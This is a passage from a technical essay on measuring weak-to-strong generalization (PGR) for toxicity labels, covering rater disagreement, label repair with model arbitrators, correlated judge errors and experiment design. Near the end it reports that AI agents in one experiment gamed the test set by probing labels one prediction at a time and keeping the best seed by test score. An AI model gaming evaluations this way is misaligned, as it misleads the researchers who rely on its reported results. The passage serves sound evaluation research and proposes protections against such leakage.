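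The deconvolution doesn't change this. Putting p* in place of p gives

|2p* − 1| = |2p − 1| / (1 − 2f), up to a maximum of 1

If the flip rate f were the same for all comments, the factor 1 − 2f would cancel in PGR, except for comments that reach the maximum. In practice raters flip more often on comments with close votes, so the deconvolution restores some of the weight those comments lost.

Suppose raters split nine to one on half the test comments and six to four on the other half, and the ceiling leads the supervisor by 12 points on each half. The student recovers 40% of that lead on the clear comments and none of it on the close ones. Its PGR is 0.20 against majority labels and 0.32 against raw votes. With a flip probability of 0.05 on the clear comments and 0.176 on the close ones, its PGR is 0.30 against primary labels. As long as the ceiling beats the supervisor at every level of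 agreement, this kind of re-scoring cannot raise PGR above its highest value at any single level, which is 0.40 here. If PGR is low on the comments where raters nearly all agree, scoring against individual votes won't turn a low overall PGR into a high one.

There are two exceptions. The first is a dataset that labels a comment toxic even when fewer than half the raters did, for example at a threshold of 30%. Scoring against individual votes then favors the opposite label for comments that between 30% and 50% of raters called toxic. The second is AUC, which compares pairs of comments. Two comments with toxic shares of 0.9 and 0.6 are both toxic under majority labels, so AUC ignores which of them a model ranks higher. Under individual votes, ranking the first comment higher earns credit in proportion to the 0.3 difference in their toxic shares. PGR in AUC can therefore rise if the student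 is better than the ceiling at judging degrees of toxicity.

Researchers who study rater disagreement already score models against individual raters. Schouten and colleagues compare predictions with each person's annotations in ToxiREX because every annotator may have a different implication of the comment in mind. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), an overview of a competition on learning from disagreement, computes the share of raters whose labels a system got wrong on each item, then averages over items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, instead reports the share of wrong predictions across all comment-rater pairs.

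The two averages are equal if every comment has the same number of raters, but in Civil Comments the number varies widely. In an average over pairs, the comment with 4,936 raters would count as much as 1,234 comments with four raters each. Averaging within each comment first gives every comment equal weight.

*What Majority Labels Hide* also compares the predicted share of votes with the actual share. That measure suits models trained on vote shares. A model trained on majority labels would lose points for confident predictions even if it predicted every majority correctly.

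### Scoring by rater group

Changing the raters can change which answer is right. To score against one group, an experimenter keeps only that group's votes. If a share q of the group agrees with a comment's original label, the comment's weight is 2q − 1, which is negative when most of the group rejects the label. A model that repeats the original label on such a comment lowers its score.

Suppose 90% of a group accepts the original label on nine tenths of the comments, and only 20% accepts it on the rest. The weights are then 0.8 and −0.6. The leads over the supervisor in matching the original labels are as follows, in percentage points.

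| | Labels the group accepts | Labels the group rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 4 | −10 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 20 |

PGR is 2.6 / 11 = 0.24 against the original labels and 3.48 / 6 = 0.58 against the group's votes. The predictions are the same, but the ceiling no longer gets credit for matching labels that this group considers wrong. PGR can also fall if the student has learned the original raters' habits more than the ceiling has.

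PGR is hard to measure against the votes of a small group because there are so few of them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses 107,620 social media comments that five people each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the 11,262 raters in its test set, 424 are Hispanic. If raters saw random comments, only about 174 in every 1,000 comments would have a Hispanic rater, usually just one. With the gap of 0.12 from the earlier examples, the standard error of PGR on those comments would be about 0.27, even if each of those votes were a perfect reference. For the 54 raters who are Hispanic, male and conservative, only about 24 comments in 1,000 would remain, and the resulting PGR would be too noisy to interpret.

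The comments that a group rated may also be easier or harder than the others. A fair comparison scores the same comments twice, once with the group's votes and once with an equal number of votes from other raters. Shuffling the group labels shows how large a difference chance alone would produce, as with the group differences discussed earlier.

### Simulated juries

Jury learning predicts the missing votes. Gordon and colleagues combined a language model with a recommender system to make a model that learns from the text, the groups a rater belongs to and the rater's earlier ratings. A user specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts every member's rating of the comment, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of the 100 averages. It rejects any group with too few raters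 to fill the seats.

On comments it had not seen, the jury learning model's predictions were off by 0.61 points per rater on average. A standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone was off by 0.90, and a version that knew only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so much of the gain came from each rater's own past ratings. The standard classifier's error was much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

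Sixteen online community moderators designed juries for a fictional platform. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's own rater pool, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. The comparison changes both the make-up of the jury and the model that makes the predictions. Jury learning was also closer than the standard classifier to the average ratings of the original raters, so some of the 13.6% probably comes from a better model rather than a different jury. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of reference labels that are wrong by the moderators' standard, which would be enough to change a PGR drastically.

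Simulated votes are also least reliable for the raters an experimenter most needs to simulate, those who often disagree with the others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters on 46 datasets and found these raters harder to predict. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of its largest possible value. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. An algorithm that pulls dissenters toward the majority will make a jury of dissenters look more conventional than it is, and the new PGR will be too close to the old one.

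Some datasets also have too few votes per rater for this kind of model. HateXplain has three votes on each of its 20,148 posts, but *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) could model only the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts. A simulated jury is therefore better for finding comments where a group may disagree with the label than for determining what the group thinks. Real members of the group can then vote on those comments.

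### Repairing the labels

HH-RLHF has no individual votes, so re-scoring an experiment on it requires new judgments. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, collected new judgments for part of the HH-RLHF test split, which has 8,552 pairs of answers. Reviewing every pair would be expensive, so they first looked for suspicious ones. For each pair, they found the 15 conversations with the most similar prompts. They then measured how the probability that a Qwen model gives to the human-preferred answer changes when the model first sees one of these conversations with its label.

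Pairs whose average change was extreme in either direction relative to their neighbors went on a list of 450. A large fall suggests that the label contradicts the labels of similar conversations. A large rise usually occurs when the model initially assigned the human choice a very low probability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive, and the human label favors an answer that suggests trying it out first over one that recommends taking a bus or an Uber.

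Song and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test split. The sanitized version leaves out all 191 pairs. The repaired version reverses the labels of 142 pairs and leaves out the other 49, where the arbitrator found fault with both labels it compared. They scored models trained on either the original training labels or training labels repaired in the same way.

| Test split | Usable pairs | Accuracy, original training labels | Accuracy, repaired training labels |
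|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,535 | 68.45% | 68.96% |
| Sanitized | 8,344 | 69.19% | 69.76% |
| Repaired | 8,486 | 69.18% | 69.77% |

Correcting the test labels raised each model's accuracy by less than one point, which is unsurprising because only 2.2% of the labels changed. The effect on PGR could be larger. In the earlier worked example, with 2.2% of labels faulty, the student that matched 40% of the faulty labels would have a measured PGR of 0.55 and a corrected PGR of 0.65. That difference is too small to explain a PGR of 0.2.

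However, the repair may have missed most of the errors. Gemini also judged randomly chosen test pairs and found fault with the label in 18.4% of them, compared with 31.5% of the flagged pairs. At the 18.4% rate, the test split would contain nearly 1,600 wrong labels, about eight times as many as Song and colleagues corrected. Alternatively, Gemini may call labels wrong too often. Its instructions ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, but the crowd workers were given neither that rule nor a definition of harm. A label that breaks the rule can still accurately record a crowd worker's preference.

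Song and colleagues gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, which often disagreed with Gemini and with each other. All three models gave the same verdict on 48% of pairs, and any two agreed on 60% to 68%. The three found errors in 38.4%, 35.0% and 25.2% of the pairs. At those rates, all three would agree about a third of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. These figures also imply a Cohen's kappa of at most about 0.3 between any two models, which is no higher than crowd workers usually reach on toxicity. The pairs were the suspicious ones, where agreement should be hardest. But the disagreement isn't mainly random, since Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 training pairs when asked again.

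At least two of the three arbitrators agreed on 118 errors, at least 20 of which were not among Gemini's 191. All three agreed on only 38. Such disagreement also occurs outside HH-RLHF. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the safety labels for BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers, even when both models came from the same family.

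### Arbitrators that share the student's mistakes

Song and colleagues also had three other models judge which answer in each pair was better. The models' choices differed from the human label on 35% to 39% of the whole test split, 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, and 87% to 95% of the 38 unanimous ones. The higher rates are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they seem, because they partly result from how the pairs were selected. Pairs were flagged using a Qwen model's probabilities, and two of the three models are Qwen models. Even on flagged pairs whose labels Gemini upheld, the three models' choices differed from the label 53% to 61% of the time.

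A deeper objection, which Song and colleagues acknowledge, is that the arbitrator and the tested models may agree because they learned similar things from similar training data, not because they are right. A model arbitrator could then replace the raters' mistakes with mistakes typical of models, and the student would get credit for making them too.

Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have accuracies of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.80 on 1,000 comments, for a PGR of 0.4. The arbitrator wrongly reverses 20 correct labels because of an error that large models tend to share. The student makes the same error on all 20 comments. The ceiling makes it on only 10, because it was trained on human labels that partly corrected it. The supervisor is also wrong on 10. Under the new labels, the supervisor and ceiling each gain 10 correct answers and lose 10, so their accuracies stay the same, while the student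 gains 20 and rises to 0.76. PGR rises to 0.6 even though the student hasn't improved.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far model judges share their errors. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is approximately

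n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. For these three that is 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which is worse than the average single judge. So when three arbitrators agree that a safety label is wrong, that is little more evidence than one arbitrator's verdict.

But this result also depends on reference labels. Hossain and colleagues count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the dataset's label. If the label is wrong, three judges who correct it will appear to share an error. The researchers found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels on another dataset barely changed the correlation, but they concede that systematic label errors could distort it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the same problem. Two different kinds of model judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the data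 could not show whether shared training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the raters was responsible.

Picking an arbitrator from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, but also between models that are more accurate. On RewardBench, a general collection of preference pairs, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between top models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a top model and a small open one was only 0.07. The objection is therefore weaker when the student is a small open model and the arbitrator is much stronger, as is usual in academic weak-to-strong experiments. It is stronger when a company uses its best model to judge another of similar ability.

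Human review can show whether an arbitrator favors one label. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators reviewed an automated safety judge's verdicts. They changed between 5 and 15 of 76 "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but at most 3 of 76 "safe" verdicts to "unsafe". Scoring against labels repaired by this judge would reward a student model for being overcautious.

The raw match between an arbitrator and human votes is harder to interpret. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each sampled item. Their individual votes matched a language model's labels 88.1% of the time for the basic questions but 72.6% for chatbot answers. Because people disagree more about answers, 72.6% could be close to the noise ceiling or well below it. Comparing the model's match rate with a human rater's on the same items would show which is the case.

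### Which method to use

If the dataset has individual votes, the experimenter should start by scoring all three models against every vote, averaging within each comment first, which takes little extra work. The deconvolution is worth adding if there are enough repeated questions. Gordon and colleagues recommend at least ten bands of comments, each with 100 or more comments that raters judged at least twice. Without repeats, the experimenter can use the matrix method instead, but should report the result for raw votes beside it, because a high flip probability erases minority opinions. The main result to check is PGR by level of agreement. If PGR is low even on comments with lopsided votes, the remaining possible explanations are that the whole pool of raters shares a habit or that the student actually learned little.

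Testing whether a shared habit is to blame requires votes from other people, which are also the best option when the dataset has no individual votes. Only comments on which the three models disagree need new labels, because a comment on which all three give the same answer adds nothing to either gap in accuracy. If each pair of models disagrees on 25% of comments, all three agree on 62.5%, so 375 of every 1,000 comments need new labels. The new raters should see neither the models' answers nor the old labels. Several people should judge each comment, and for comments about a particular group, they should include enough members of that group to score the models separately against their votes.

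The experimenter also has to decide how much to tell the raters. According to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), precise definitions can lead raters to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That is desirable if the labels should follow a written policy, but it defeats the purpose if they should record what people find offensive.

A model arbitrator makes sense when there are too many comments for people to judge. It should review every comment on which the three models differ, not only those where a model gives the label a low probability, because that selection favors models similar to the one used to make it. People should then judge a random sample of its verdicts, including labels it left unchanged. Hossain and colleagues needed about 100 trusted labels to estimate how much their judges shared errors. If the budget allows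 no human judgments, the experimenter can compute PGR separately with several arbitrators and report the full range. If PGR ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the result depends too much on the choice of arbitrator to support a conclusion about recovery.

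## Designing an experiment that separates label noise from a weak learning signal

Re-scoring can show that a low PGR depends on the labels, but it can't change what the models learned in training. Researchers who can still train models have better options. They can deliberately add errors to labels they trust, take training and test labels from different people, have trained raters relabel part of the test set, and measure how often the student copies its supervisor. Nobody seems to have published a weak-to-strong experiment on toxicity that does all of this, though several studies come close to doing one of these steps.

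All four steps should use the same pair of models, and that pair should also be tested on a few tasks unrelated to safety, because PGR varies a lot between such tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) finetuned Qwen-14B on labels from the much smaller GPT-2. PGR was 0.46 on SciQ (science questions), 0.21 on CosmosQA (commonsense questions about short texts) and 0.04 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). If the same models had a PGR of 0.2 on toxicity, that would be within the range of the other tasks, and there would be no deficit to explain.

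### Step 1: Plant errors in reliable labels

SciQ is a good dataset to start with because the gap between the supervisor, which got 64.7% right, and the strong ceiling, at 93.4%, is wide. The student got 77.9%, so PGR has room to fall. On BoolQ the student beat its supervisor by less than a point, so planted errors could hardly shrink that gain.

The researcher trains all three models twice, once on clean labels and once on labels with planted errors, and scores both sets of models against clean and faulty test labels. If only the test labels change, any change in PGR is a measurement effect because the models are the same, whereas a difference that appears when only the training labels change comes from what the models learned.

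If errors are random, flipping 15% of the labels corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, and flipping 25% corresponds to a kappa of 0.25. With 25% of the test labels flipped, the three accuracies should fall to about 57.4%, 64.0% and 71.7%, and PGR should still be 0.46. If PGR moves outside its bootstrap interval, the scoring code probably has a bug.

Patterned errors should resemble the toxicity case, in which raters mark a comment as toxic because it names a group. In SciQ, the researcher could mark every proposed answer as correct whenever the question contains a word from a chosen list. Half of the proposed answers are already correct, so a list that matches 20% of the questions makes 10% of the labels wrong. Repeating this at several rates shows how many patterned errors are needed to lower the measured PGR from 0.46 to 0.2, if any amount can. The answer will depend on how easily the models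 learn the pattern, so a subtler pattern is also worth trying, such as a topic that no single word identifies.

Burns and colleagues have already planted random and patterned errors in the weak labels of datasets including SciQ, but they kept the reference labels clean. Their results therefore show how supervisor errors affect the student, but not how faulty reference labels affect the ceiling or the score.

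### Step 2: Split the raters

The second step needs a toxicity dataset that includes individual votes. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used three such datasets to study how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) produced another for *Agreeing to Disagree*, in which five crowd workers judged each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter.

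| Dataset | Texts | Raters per text | Suitable use | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, three new rater pools | 25,500 | 15, five from each pool | Splitting by pool | Goyal and colleagues |
| Stanford toxicity dataset | 107,620 | 5 | Random splits, large test sets | Pandita and colleagues |
| Tweets on three topics | 10,753 | 5 | PGR by level of agreement | Leonardelli and colleagues |
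| DICES | 350 | 123 | Estimating the noise ceiling | Pandita and colleagues |

DICES has the most votes per text but too few texts to measure PGR precisely. Even with perfect labels and a 12-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.2 on 350 conversations would have an interval from about −0.3 to 0.6.

In a random split, the researcher assigns half of the raters to training and half to testing, then discards training raters' votes on test items and test raters' votes on training items. This prevents the ceiling model from scoring higher by learning the quirks of individuals who also labeled the test set. It doesn't remove habits the whole pool shares, because both halves have them.

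To detect those, the researcher has to split by rater pool. With the three Civil Comments pools, the supervisor and the ceiling could train on the control pool's majority labels for 20,400 comments, and the supervisor would label half of those comments for the student. The researcher would then score all three models on the remaining 5,100 comments, using the votes of the control, LGBTQ and African American pools in turn. If PGR changes between pools by more than random shuffling of the raters would produce, the habits of the control pool, the other pools, or both have affected the score.

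Annotator pools can differ in a consistent direction. In one dataset from the SemEval competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized, three Muslim immigrants and three other people rated tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Whenever all three members of one group disagreed with all three of the other, the immigrants had labeled the tweet as hate speech and the other group had not.

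Goyal and colleagues came closest to this design with their three small pool-trained models, but had no weak supervisor or student. They also tested Perspective, which had far more training data. Of the four models, Perspective had the highest AUC on Civil Comments (0.974) and the lowest on HateCheck (0.664). Its familiarity with how people label news comments could explain part of this, though HateCheck's sentences are also very different. A strong ceiling could likewise have an advantage over a student because it is familiar with how the test data was labeled.

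### Side effects of keeping only clear comments

A tempting shortcut is to drop the comments on which raters disagree and compute PGR on the rest. But the clear comments are also easier. Leonardelli and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets with votes of five to zero or four to one, then tested them at each level of agreement:

| Votes on the test tweets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Five to zero | 0.860 |
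| Four to one | 0.768 |
| Three to two | 0.574 |

If PGR rises on the clear comments, the cause may be better labels or easier texts, and we can't tell which from the filtered score. If the supervisor already gets most of the clear comments right, the gap between it and the strong ceiling may also shrink, which makes PGR erratic.

Even when annotators split three to two, the majority label contains information that a random label doesn't. Classifiers trained only on tweets with such split votes had an F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones.

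Filtering for unanimous comments also removes those on which a minority notices something the others miss. It would remove every Brexit tweet that the three immigrants considered hateful and the three other raters did not. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) cites earlier work in which people with negative beliefs about a group were less likely to label speech against it as hateful. If so, the abuse in a test set of unanimous comments would mostly be the kind that even prejudiced raters recognize.

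It is better to keep all the comments and report PGR separately for each level of agreement, again using different votes to sort the comments and to score the models. To find out whether a low PGR on contested comments comes from their difficulty or from noise in their labels, the researcher needs a second set of labels for the same comments.

### Step 3: Relabel part of the test set under a written policy

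Trained raters can supply those labels. The researcher writes the policy, including rules for quoted insults, reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse, before computing any PGR. The raters practice on other comments and discuss their mistakes, then label the test comments without seeing the old labels or the models' answers.

Training won't make annotators unanimous. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), students with detailed instructions reached an alpha of only 0.56 on toxicity. If that disagreement came from independent mistakes, a majority vote of three such raters would be wrong about 4% of the time and would preserve 91% of each gap between models. If the raters instead disagree about how to read the policy, more votes won't help, and the policy needs another rule.

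As with re-scoring, only the comments on which the models disagree need new labels. At the 25% disagreement rate assumed earlier, a test set of 1,600 has about 600 of them. The raters should also label a random 200 of the other 1,000, because step 4 requires an estimate of how often all three models are wrong together.

Raters should be able to record that the policy doesn't settle whether a comment is toxic, much as annotators in Schouten and colleagues' study could accept another annotator's different answer as correct. The researcher can then compute PGR with and without those comments.

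The policy must specify which differences between groups count as errors, a decision that researchers often avoid. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modeling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that most fairness evaluations in this area describe differences without judging them.

Leonardelli and colleagues have already relabeled offensive-language data, though with crowd workers instead of trained raters. They collected five new votes on each of 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval, a competition on detecting offensive language. The new majority differed from the official label on 75 tweets, or 6.4%. Half of those were among the 113 tweets with three-to-two votes. The label changed on about a third of these 113 tweets, compared with under 4% of the rest. Leonardelli and colleagues did not score a weak-to-strong student against the new labels.

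### Step 4: Measure copying and prompt the strong model

A student that learned little beyond its supervisor's answers will repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Some repetition is normal, because both models find the same comments hard. The ceiling provides a baseline, since it never trained on the supervisor's answers. Suppose the three models have accuracies of 0.70, 0.724 and 0.82 on 1,000 comments, which gives a PGR of 0.2:

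| | Supervisor right (700 comments) | Supervisor wrong (300 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 664 | 60 |
| Ceiling right | 640 | 180 |

The student repeats 80% of the supervisor's mistakes, while the ceiling repeats 40%. The student also agrees with the supervisor on 904 comments but gets only 724 right, so it fits the weak labels much better than the truth. By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement with its supervisor was lower than its accuracy in a handful of settings where their confidence loss worked best.

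This measurement needs the new labels from step 3. If 25% of the original labels are wrong at random and the supervisor's true accuracy is 0.70, then 44% of its apparent mistakes are correct answers. A student that gives the same answers on those comments is right, but would appear to be copying the supervisor's mistakes.

Prompting shows what the strong model can do without training on this task. The researcher puts the policy in the prompt and asks for a label, then repeats this with a few labeled examples added. If the prompted model scores far above the student on the new labels, it could already apply the policy, and finetuning on the weak labels either failed to bring out that ability or overrode it.

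Comparing the prompted model with the ceiling is also useful. If the prompted model is well behind the ceiling on the original labels but matches it on the new ones, part of the ceiling's lead came from learning the raters' habits. Random errors in the original labels would make the prompted model's deficit on them look smaller, not larger.

Both measurements exist for other tasks. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but a prompt with five correctly labeled examples became competitive with finetuning for the largest models. Wen and colleagues used a prompting baseline on chat preferences, math and code, and the strong model's unaided answers were much weaker on code than on math. A poor prompted score is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the prompt may not draw it out. A good score also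 needs careful interpretation if the strong model has already had safety training, because that training may have taught it a similar policy.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation of a low toxicity PGR predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Test | Random label errors | Patterned label errors | Weak learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More test comments | Narrower interval, possibly around a higher PGR | Narrower interval around a misleading PGR | Narrower interval around the same low PGR |
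| Votes from other raters in the same pool | PGR stays within its interval | No change if the whole pool shares the habit | No change |
| Votes from a different pool | PGR stays within its interval | PGR changes, unless the pools share the habit | No change |
| Policy labels from trained raters | Same PGR with a narrower interval | PGR changes, and rises if the ceiling had learned the habit better than the student | PGR stays low |
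| Uncontested comments with policy labels | No special change | PGR rises if the habit affected these comments | PGR stays low |
| Supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats | Fewer than a PGR of 0.2 would imply | Not many more than the ceiling | Many more than the ceiling |
| Prompted strong model | No further behind the ceiling on old labels than on new ones | Further behind the ceiling on old labels than on new ones | Ahead of the student on new labels, if the prompt works |

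Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose PGR is 0.2 on the original toxicity labels, 0.35 on the policy labels and 0.5 on ordinary tasks with the same models. Then the labels account for half of the 0.3 deficit, and something else, such as a weak signal, accounts for the other half. The researcher should bootstrap the difference between the two toxicity PGRs, resampling the same comments for both, because their errors are correlated.

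### How many comments it takes

Suppose the ceiling's true accuracy is 12 points above the supervisor's, each pair of models disagrees on 25% of the comments, the classes are balanced, and each test label is one person's vote. The table shows the 95% bootstrap intervals to expect if the measured PGR is 0.2 or 0.5. The values come from a normal approximation, similar to the earlier standard error formula, that also accounts for the skew caused by a noisy denominator.

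| Kappa | Test comments | Interval around 0.2 | Interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | −0.11 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 4,000 | 0.06 to 0.33 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | −0.47 to 0.65 | −0.02 to 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | −0.07 to 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

With a kappa of 0.25 and 1,000 comments, a measured PGR of 0.2 is compatible with anything from a student worse than its supervisor to one that recovered most of the gap. With a kappa of 0.8 and the same number of comments, only about 65% of experiments would rule out a PGR of 0.5 if the true PGR were 0.2. The interval around a measured PGR of 0.2 just excludes 0.5, but the measured PGR varies from one test set to the next.

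Telling 0.2 from 0.5 in at least 80% of experiments, whichever is true, takes about 1,600 comments if kappa is 0.8 and 5,100 if it is 0.25. Agreement within the three pools was about 0.2 to 0.27, so the 5,100 held-out comments in step 2 would be just enough.

Collecting extra votes on the same comments is less efficient than labeling more comments once. With a kappa of 0.25, the majority of five independent raters is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a single rater. Using five raters therefore reduces the requirement from 5,100 comments to about 2,000, but increases the number of votes from 5,100 to 10,000. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also recommends single ratings, because rating more documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

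Other studies recommend more raters per item, but mostly for other measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that a test set of 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to separate two models by mean absolute error, which compares predicted and actual ratings. The best number also depends on the dataset. Pandita and colleagues found that the design that could detect a difference in accuracy with the fewest total ratings used one rating per comment on the Stanford toxicity data but 40 on DICES. Measuring PGR by level of agreement requires several votes per comment in any case, so a researcher may want many comments with one vote and a smaller set with ten or more.

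These numbers are minimums because they were calculated as if all votes were independent. A strict rater who labels hundreds of test comments affects all of those labels. Pandita and colleagues compared bootstraps that draw new raters for each item with bootstraps that keep the same raters across items. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value for a difference in accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they kept the raters the same. In the Stanford data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches intact raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. The bootstrap for PGR should therefore resample raters as well as comments, and whole batches if the raters worked in batches.

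The accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling matters even more than kappa. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the stronger Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, PGR on SciQ hardly changed (from 0.46 to 0.45), but the gap shrank from 28.7 points to 9.6. If the models disagreed equally often in both cases, the second experiment would need about nine times as many test questions to measure PGR with the same precision. In the safety experiment of *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, the supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so one point of student accuracy changes PGR by about seven points. The paper gives no confidence interval. A researcher can avoid such imprecise estimates by training the supervisor and the ceiling first, measuring the gap on separate development data, and choosing a smaller supervisor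 if the gap is too narrow.

### Stopping points and repeated scoring

On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, using test labels instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 10 points. Using test labels this way can also hide a weak signal by ending training before the student starts to copy the supervisor's errors.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) offers an alternative, which is to set aside some of the noisy training data and stop training when accuracy on it begins to fall. On standard image datasets, this accuracy was a reliable guide to accuracy on clean labels, even when some classes had more errors than others. The data set aside would have weak labels for the student and raters' labels for the ceiling. The method probably works less well for the student, because a supervisor's errors are easier to learn than artificial noise, and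 a student that copies them would keep improving on the weak labels. The 10-point difference that Burns and colleagues found suggests that weak labels are a poor guide to the best stopping point.

Repeated scoring leaks test labels in less obvious ways. The AI agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues trained models with many random seeds, kept the best one by test PGR, and used it to train the next model. They also found the correct label for individual items by changing one prediction and checking whether PGR rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. A better protection is a final test set that nobody uses until all choices are fixed. Burns and colleagues similarly held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods.

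### Reporting checklist

A report of PGR on a toxicity or harm task should include:

- the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's scores, with the metric, the number of test comments and the share labeled toxic
- PGR for the same models on at least two tasks unrelated to safety
- the raters' instructions, the number of votes per comment, the threshold, the rule for ties, and whether the same people labeled training and test comments
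- agreement among the raters on the test comments, both corrected for chance and for the toxic class alone
- a bootstrap interval for PGR, with a note on whether it covers comments, raters and training seeds
- PGR at each level of agreement, with the number of comments at each level
- PGR against a second set of labels, from a different rater pool or from trained raters, with the policy they used and the number of labels that changed
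- the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats, and the same share for the ceiling
- the prompted strong model's score, with the exact prompt
- the rule for when to stop training, and how many times anyone scored a model on the test set
- each model's prediction for every test comment, so that others can re-score the experiment with better labels
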